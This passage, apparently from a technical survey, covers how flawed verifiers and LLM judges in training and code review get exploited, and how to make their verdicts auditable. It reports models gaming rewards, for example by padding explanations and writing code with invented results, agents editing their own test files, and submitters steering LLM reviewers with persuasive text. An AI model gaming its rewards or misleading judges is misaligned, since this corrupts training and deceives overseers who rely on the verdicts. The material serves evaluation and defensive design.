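The lenient verifier in the table has a higher J than the strict one. But it accepts 15% of wrong answers, and that share will rise if training teaches the model to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The lenient verifier's J is 0.95 minus that share, so J drops below the strict verifier's 0.65 when the share passes 30% and turns negative above 95%.

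The average also doesn't show which answers the verifier misjudges. Suppose the lenient verifier's 15% is all one kind of wrong answer, which it always accepts. On a hard question that the model solves one time in five, an honest attempt earns 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 on average, while that kind of wrong answer always earns 1. Once the model occasionally produces such answers, training will make them more common.

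Wrong rejections tend to have the opposite effect. If the strict verifier rejects right answers because of their format, training favours formats that it accepts. If its wrong rejection rate falls from 30% to 10%, its J rises from 0.65 to 0.85. But its 5% wrong acceptance rate could also grow if the model learns to produce the wrong answers that it accepts.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an exact verifier for sums of decimal numbers. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and still improved. When it accepted answers that were only close to correct, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about training step 50. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the model had little to learn from and stopped improving.

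The verifier's starting error rate did not predict how much damage it did. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses only on one side, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the results were worse than with the full range, probably because the rewards pushed the model's answers in one direction. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model began to write code with invented results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

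These errors were artificial, but similar growth occurs with real judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. An LLM judge marked each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and three stronger models checked its marks. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of criteria newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend.

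In about a third of the errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer had left out or merely implied. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which judges give high marks for empty assurances although the required content is missing.

Even with the stronger judge, training made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. When judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred those of the untrained model. A stronger judge can't make up for a rubric that omits important criteria, and neither can a deterministic check.

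Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete software tests passed many wrong programs, but the share of such programs didn't grow over 800 training steps, apparently because the model never learned to target gaps in the tests. They therefore conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error.

A builder can look for exploitation while training runs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

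score = true quality + bias + random error

A constant bias shifts every score equally and does no harm in this model. Exploitation means the average bias rises during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers every 20 steps, and looks for a widening gap between the two sets of scores. This check would miss any error that both judges share.

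### Optimistic verifiers

Deterministic verifiers can also be exploited. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The model explains each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered and calculate the true quality of every answer.

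The true score rewards an explanation for naming the features that mattered and omitting the rest. The researchers replaced this exact verifier with seven flawed ones. One of them, the sufficiency check, tests only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. If three features decide a case and the explanation names those three and five others, it gets full marks on the sufficiency check but a true score of about 0.55.

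The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each verifier. Its true score was 0.73 at the start. Where there were two training runs, the table gives the average:

| Verifier used in training | Direction of its errors | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 0.87 |
| LLM judge | Too harsh | 0.87 |
| Rules with one missing | Too harsh | 0.86 |
| Related features treated as one | Too generous | 0.83 |
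| Checks only the decision | Too generous | 0.71 |
| No penalty for extra features | Too generous | 0.69 |
| 15% random error per feature | Too harsh | 0.66 |
| Sufficiency check | Too generous | 0.65 |

With the sufficiency check, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the number of features it named rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other run, the check's own score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because it passed nearly every answer, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

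Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores answers above their true value on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. They found that the damage, meaning the loss of true score compared with exact rewards, roughly followed this formula:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here, s is how often the verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, and u is the share of training steps in which rewards differ between answers. The factor β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s at 0.2 and u at 0.6, the loss (β × s × u) is about 0.22 for an optimistic verifier and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. Pessimism can still do harm, since enough random error did as much damage as the sufficiency check.

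In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency check always lowered the true score, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for the same amount of misranking, though the ratio was very uncertain (between 1.0 and 10.5).

The LLM judge did no measurable harm, whereas the two most heavily exploited verifiers were deterministic programs. The researchers recommend measuring how often a verifier misranks answers, and in which direction it errs, before training with it. The judge passed such a test. It also only identified which features an explanation named, and a program calculated the score. One run with one judge is little evidence, but it suggests that an LLM can be a safe part of a verifier if it only reads the answer and a program scores it.

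### What a submitter can influence

A submitter always controls the item under review, and the design determines how much of the judge's other input they control too. For their survey of judge security, Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works and reviewed 45 of them. They group these by the judge's role, such as the target of an attack or a defence against one, and not by the kind of evidence the judge reads. The following comparison therefore rests on how the designs work, not on an experiment that tested them side by side:

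| Design | Main exposure | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material only | Persuasive text in or around the item | The judge's own scepticism |
| Evidence added | The same text, plus false assurances from tools | Evidence can contradict the text |
| Evidence in place of raw material | Flaws the checks don't cover | Little of the submitter's wording gets through |
| Checks as a gate | Flaws the checks don't cover, if the judge also accepts them | Persuasion can't reverse a failed check |
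| Judge that calls tools | Text in every file or web page it opens | It can look for independent sources |
| Model prepares, tool decides | Text that misleads the model's preparation | Checks on the preparation |

A judge that reads raw material is open to persuasion because facts and claims reach it as the same kind of text. In code review, the claims can be in comments, titles or descriptions. Shahriar and colleagues point out that two common review tools, PR-Agent and CodeRabbit, put contributors' titles and descriptions in the prompt. In their experiments, text around the code generally affected verdicts 1.3 to 2 times as much when spotting a flaw required understanding what the code does as when the flaw had a recognisable pattern. Fixed rules also tend to miss flaws that require such understanding.

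Tool output contains less of the submitter's wording than the raw material does, but it has gaps and can include false assurances, which models often accept without checking. The tool makes the same errors each time, so anyone who knows about one can exploit it. But a developer can close a gap for all future submissions by adding a rule, and there is no comparable fix for persuasive wording.

Error rates measured on ordinary work can understate how often a manipulative submitter will succeed. Suppose a check misses 50% of serious flaws and a judge misses 40%, independently of each other. If both must accept a change, only 20% of seriously flawed changes get through. But a submitter who deliberately chooses a flaw the check can't detect only has to fool the judge, which raises the success rate to at least 40%, and persuasive text may raise it further. Error rates measured on earlier answers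 also stop applying during training, once the answers have adapted to the verifier.

Triage is more exposed to persuasion than a gate, because text that misleads the LLM can make it dismiss a correct alarm.

### Who controls the evidence?

Precomputed evidence protects a judge only if the submitter can't write or alter it. A test report that a contributor attaches to a change is only a claim, so the builder needs to run the tests on their own machine. The builder also needs to control the tests and the tool's settings, which often sit in the project under review. The coding agents in EvilGenie, for example, could edit the test files in their working folder.

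A signature can confirm that a report came from the builder's system, provided that a program verifies it before the judge sees the report.

Even genuine evidence reaches the judge as text in the prompt, so the judge might mistake a comment about a scan for the result of one. Labels can help distinguish the two, but only if the judge uses them. A gate avoids this problem because the result of the check goes directly from one program to another, and no wording in the submission can change it.

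### Removing the submitter's text

Builders can also remove persuasive text before the judge sees it. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found that framing text around a code change led LLM reviewers to miss known flaws, and that removing this text restored detection in every affected case.

Warning the judge seems less effective. Shahriar and colleagues found that standard prompt instructions, such as to ignore everything except the code, did not prevent manipulation. Liu and Gao cite a study in which separating code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling models to distrust the comments. They also cite a 100-sample test in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the size of the risk probably depends on the model and the text.

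Removing text can deprive the judge of information it needs. If a change deletes a limit on refunds, the description may be the only place to learn whether this was intended. A builder could ask for one verdict on whether the code is safe, based on the code alone, and another on whether it does what the description promises. The description could then influence only the second verdict. The judge would still see the names of functions and variables, which can also mislead.

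*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a similar principle in training. Deterministic programs handle the criteria they can check, and for the rest, the judge sees only the context each criterion requires. This gives the model being trained fewer ways to earn rewards with irrelevant text.

Fact-checkers and monitors can't remove as much text, because a claim consists of its author's words and a monitor needs to see what the agent told the user. A builder can at least have a program mark who wrote each passage and show the agent's statements next to the record of its actions.

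## Which design leaves a verdict that others can check?

A verdict is easiest to check when a tool decides it, because anyone can run the same tool on the same input. When an LLM decides, a log can show what the judge received but not which part of it determined the verdict. To find that out, someone has to change the evidence and run the judge again.

An auditor, meaning anyone who has to rely on a verdict without trusting the judge, may want to get the same verdict again (repeatability), see what it rested on (grounds), or test whether other evidence would have changed it (dependence). The ratings below rest mainly on how the designs work, not on an experiment that compared all six:

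| Design | Repeatability | Grounds | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material only | Fair: close cases vary between runs | Poor: only the judge's own explanation | Fair: someone must edit the material and rerun the judge |
| Evidence added | Fair: the checks repeat exactly, the judge may not | Fair: the log lists the findings but not their weight | Good: swap one finding and rerun |
| Evidence in place of raw material | Fair: same reason | Fair: better if each entry links to the original text | Good: same method |
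| Checks as a gate | Good for a failed check, fair for an approval | Good for a failed check, fair for an approval | Good: a failed check blocks approval whatever the judge concludes |
| Judge that calls tools | Poor: it may run different checks each time | Fair: the log lists every check it ran | Poor: one altered result can change every later step |
| Model prepares, tool decides | Good if someone saves the preparation | Good: anyone can inspect the preparation | Good: edit the preparation and rerun the tool |

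### Identical input, different verdicts

Builders often try to make a judge repeatable by fixing the model version and setting its temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested this with four judges on Google's cloud platform, which compared pairs of answers to 500 difficult prompts, ten times each. Two runs on the same pair disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

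These averages combine easy and close cases. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on roughly seven out of eight items. On the rest, a pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. (If a judge's ten verdicts split 8–2, 16 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 36%.) An auditor is most likely to examine disputed verdicts, which may well be among these close cases.

Ayyagari did not isolate the cause but suspects the way cloud servers process many requests together. This can change how numbers are rounded, and a tiny difference can change the outcome of a close choice.

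*Jagged Judges* (2026) similarly reports that leading models changed 2–9% of their verdicts in mechanical repeats. The rates rise with more randomness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini 50 times on each of 29 pairs of closely matched answers. At the default temperature, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. At zero temperature, the share fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Matching the 50-run majority 95% of the time at the default temperature took a vote among 11 runs. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers, which may explain some of the variation.

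A repeatable verdict can still depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open-weight judges on 100 pairs of answers. None changed a verdict when given the same pairs a second time, but each changed between 19 and 47 verdicts when the two answers in each pair were swapped.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

An LLM judge usually explains its verdict, and an auditor can compare the explanation with the code. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give an example like this one:

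```
cache_remove(cache, key);  /* removes entry e */
if (--e->refs == 0) {
    free(e);
    audit_log(key, e->name);
}
```

The third line releases the memory that holds `e`, and the fourth line then reads from it. A model correctly reported a use of memory after its release but attributed it to the second line, because it misinterpreted the comment to mean that `cache_remove` releases `e`. That function only removes a key from an index. A programmer who followed this explanation could change the second line and leave the bug in place.

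Two experts read four models' explanations for 64 functions with this type of bug and their 64 fixed versions. Hu and colleagues conclude that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the figure appears lower for most models in their detailed results. Between 19% and 34% of each model's explanations included claims about unseen code or project conventions that the experts could not verify. Only Claude Sonnet 5 often cited outside facts, such as a known vulnerability. These claims appeared in 44% of its explanations, and 61% of them were wrong. Up to about 61% of Claude Sonnet 5's explanations could have at least one of these problems, compared with no more than 28% for any other model.

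*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard, checking whether the explanation identified the true cause of the flaw. Across ten mostly older models, 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) came with the wrong cause. Telling the model which type of flaw to look for lowered the share from 34.6% to 26.1%. GPT-5 judged whether each explanation matched the true cause, and people who checked a sample found that about 9% of its rejections were wrong.

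An accuracy score would count all these verdicts as successes. Hu and colleagues had models fill in a structured record instead of writing freely, so that the errors would be easier to find. The record lists each variable, each operation that allocates, releases or reads memory, the path where the operation happens, and the resulting state. For the code above, it would show that `cache_remove` changes `e` from "allocated" to "freed".

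An eight-stage audit then compares the record with the code and checks the record for contradictions. Five stages use only ordinary programs, and the other three call an LLM for questions such as whether a claim relies on an outside assumption. Hu and colleagues report that the audit exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that an LLM judge missed when it read free-form explanations. The audit covers only the code supplied to the model. If the body of `cache_remove` is missing, the audit can establish that nothing in the supplied code shows the function releasing `e`, but not what the function does.

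### Checking the logic of an explanation

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, go further and translate the explanation into formal logic. Their method divides a correct explanation into two steps:

code ⇒ model's claims

model's claims ⇒ conclusion

An LLM extracts claims about the code, such as "this variable has no initial value on line 375" and "its value reaches line 2538". A logic program then checks whether the conclusion follows from these claims. The verdict also depends on the claims being true of the code.

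The researchers first tested this on explanations of 20 known bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. An agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The verifier confirmed only 18 of these, because the LLM often left out claims during the translation. Repeating the extraction five times and combining the results raised the number to 36, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. The verifier never confirmed an invalid explanation, so its confirmations were informative, unlike its "don't know" answers.

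They also tested the method on 20 pairs of programs, where the agent had to decide whether the two did the same thing. One pair differed only in the order of a loop's conditions:

| First version | Second version |
|---|---|
| `str[i] != 0 && i < len` | `i < len && str[i] != 0` |

The first version reads the character before checking that `i` is within the text, so it can read past the end of the text if `i` starts too high. The agent labeled the two versions equivalent, although its formal claims recorded the different order. The verifier detected the difference and rejected the conclusion.

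The agent was wrong about eight pairs, and the verifier caught six of these errors. It also rejected three of the agent's 12 correct answers, including one about a `switch` statement rewritten as an equivalent chain of `if` statements, which the formal language could not describe precisely enough.

The main gap is the first step, which Sistla and colleagues left for future work. Like the solver in LLM4PFA, the verifier would accept the false premise that `n` always equals `count` in the Android driver.

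### A program that triggers the bug

A program that triggers the bug lets others confirm it without checking the model's reasons. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques* (2026), Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues had models judge static-analysis alerts and also write such programs.

The judging used two methods to reduce errors, both of which run the model several times. A consistency check tests whether the verdicts agree. In a reasoning evaluation, an LLM reads the reasoning from each run and chooses a verdict. Both can catch an error that occurs in only some runs, but the consistency check can't detect one that the model makes every time.

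With these techniques, o4-mini and two open-weight models flagged at least 98% of real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of false alarms on each of three test suites. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 alarms were real, the models would dismiss at most two bugs and leave at most about 47 false alarms to review. The LLM judges did far worse on alarms about Android drivers, where even the cautious version of Codex dismissed more than a quarter of the bugs. However, two of the three suites, Juliet and FormAI, consist mostly of small programs that are much easier to analyse than a kernel.

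Memorization may also have helped o4-mini on Juliet, a public test suite, because the model could often identify the test cases even after the researchers disguised them. Klieber and colleagues therefore rely mainly on FormAI, whose alarms they labelled themselves, and they kept those labels unpublished. In a few cases, the model's explanation convinced them that their own label was wrong, so a written explanation can be useful even if it isn't proof.

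A trigger program gives an auditor stronger evidence. For the driver, it could send a request with a count of −4,294,967,279 and run the code with a sanitizer, which would report the write past the end of `items`. Anyone could repeat the run to confirm the bug without relying on the model's reasons for suspecting it.

A crash alone does not confirm a bug, because the trigger may be unrealistic. *FalseCrashReducer* (2025) explains that functions deep inside a program often rely on earlier code to check their input, so calling them directly can cause crashes that never happen in normal use. For example, a trigger that copied the driver's loop and set `n` to 40 would crash, although the real driver rejects a count of 40. Klieber and colleagues therefore checked each trigger's validity, and the check rejected every trigger aimed at a false alarm.

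*Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) replays the input against the project's unmodified source code to guard against unrealistic triggers. It then saves the replay program, the sanitizer's trace and a report of the verdict so others can reproduce the result.

No trigger program can justify dismissing an alarm. The nearest equivalent for dismissals is EVIDENT's saved harness. Li and colleagues point out that it expresses the model's choices as a program that others can restrict and check.

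### Which evidence decided the verdict?

When an LLM decides the verdict, a log shows only that the evidence was in its prompt. Suppose a judge receives the fix to the driver along with the alarm "index may exceed 15". It rejects the fix and correctly explains that the conversion to 32 bits defeats the check. The judge may have found this problem by reading the code, or accepted the alarm and then looked for a reason. The log and the explanation could be identical in both cases.

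An explanation is unfaithful if it omits or misstates what produced the verdict, even if all its claims about the code are true. An auditor can't detect this by comparing the explanation with the code. Faithfulness matters when the auditor wants to predict how the judge will behave if the next alarm is missing or false.

The test is to change the evidence and keep everything else the same. In this invented example, two judges each review the driver 20 times under three conditions:

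| Evidence in the prompt | Judge A rejects the fix | Judge B rejects the fix |
|---|---|---|
| "Index may exceed 15" | 18 times | 18 times |
| None | 17 times | 4 times |
| "n is at most 16" (false) | 17 times | 1 time |

Judge A hardly depends on the evidence, while Judge B mostly follows it. One run per condition would not be enough to tell them apart, because a judge can change its verdict on a close case even when the prompt is the same.

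Liu and Gao applied this kind of test to many functions. For only 11 of 83 functions, replacing true notes with false assurances changed whether deepseek-chat found the flaw. The notes were in the prompt every time, so a log would have listed them as evidence for all 83 verdicts.

Removing evidence to see whether the verdict changes, as researchers have done in fact-checking, can also understate how much the judge relied on it. If an analyser and a failed test reveal the same flaw, the judge may still reject the change when either one is removed. An auditor who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, and would have to remove both to see their effect.

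### What belongs in the record?

An auditor can repeat these tests only if the builder has saved enough:

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The material and the version of the project it came from | The decisive line may be in another file |
| Each tool's version, rules and settings, including build settings | Other settings can produce other findings |
| The tool's full output, including errors and timeouts | An empty report may mean that the analysis failed |
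| The complete prompt, in its original order | Order alone can change a verdict |
| The model's exact version and settings | A new version may judge differently |
| The full answer and verdict from every run, with any tool calls | A single verdict can hide a close vote |

In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable, mostly because Gemini reached its output length limit before giving a verdict. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem.

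Liu and Gao's public package is nearly a full record, with their analyser, the evidence for every condition, all the models' answers and the scripts that calculate the results. But even with a complete record, others may not be able to rerun the judge. During Ayyagari's study, the platform withdrew an older Gemini model that was meant to be part of a comparison. A builder can avoid this by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy.

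A record also needs a rule for when a verdict expires. *sast triage*, a small open-source tool that judges analysers' alarms, requires a dismissal to cite a file and line, and it discards the verdict when any cited line changes. This rule works only if the judge cites every line that matters. If a dismissal of the driver alarm cited the check but not the declaration of `count`, the verdict would stay in force after someone changed `count` from 32 to 64 bits.

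Even with all of this, the record would not show that the evidence was true, because a faulty tool repeats its error on every run. It also would not show which evidence decided the verdict, unless the builder had saved runs with altered evidence. The record could omit runs that gave an unwelcome answer, so the builder should set the number of runs and the rule for combining them in advance.
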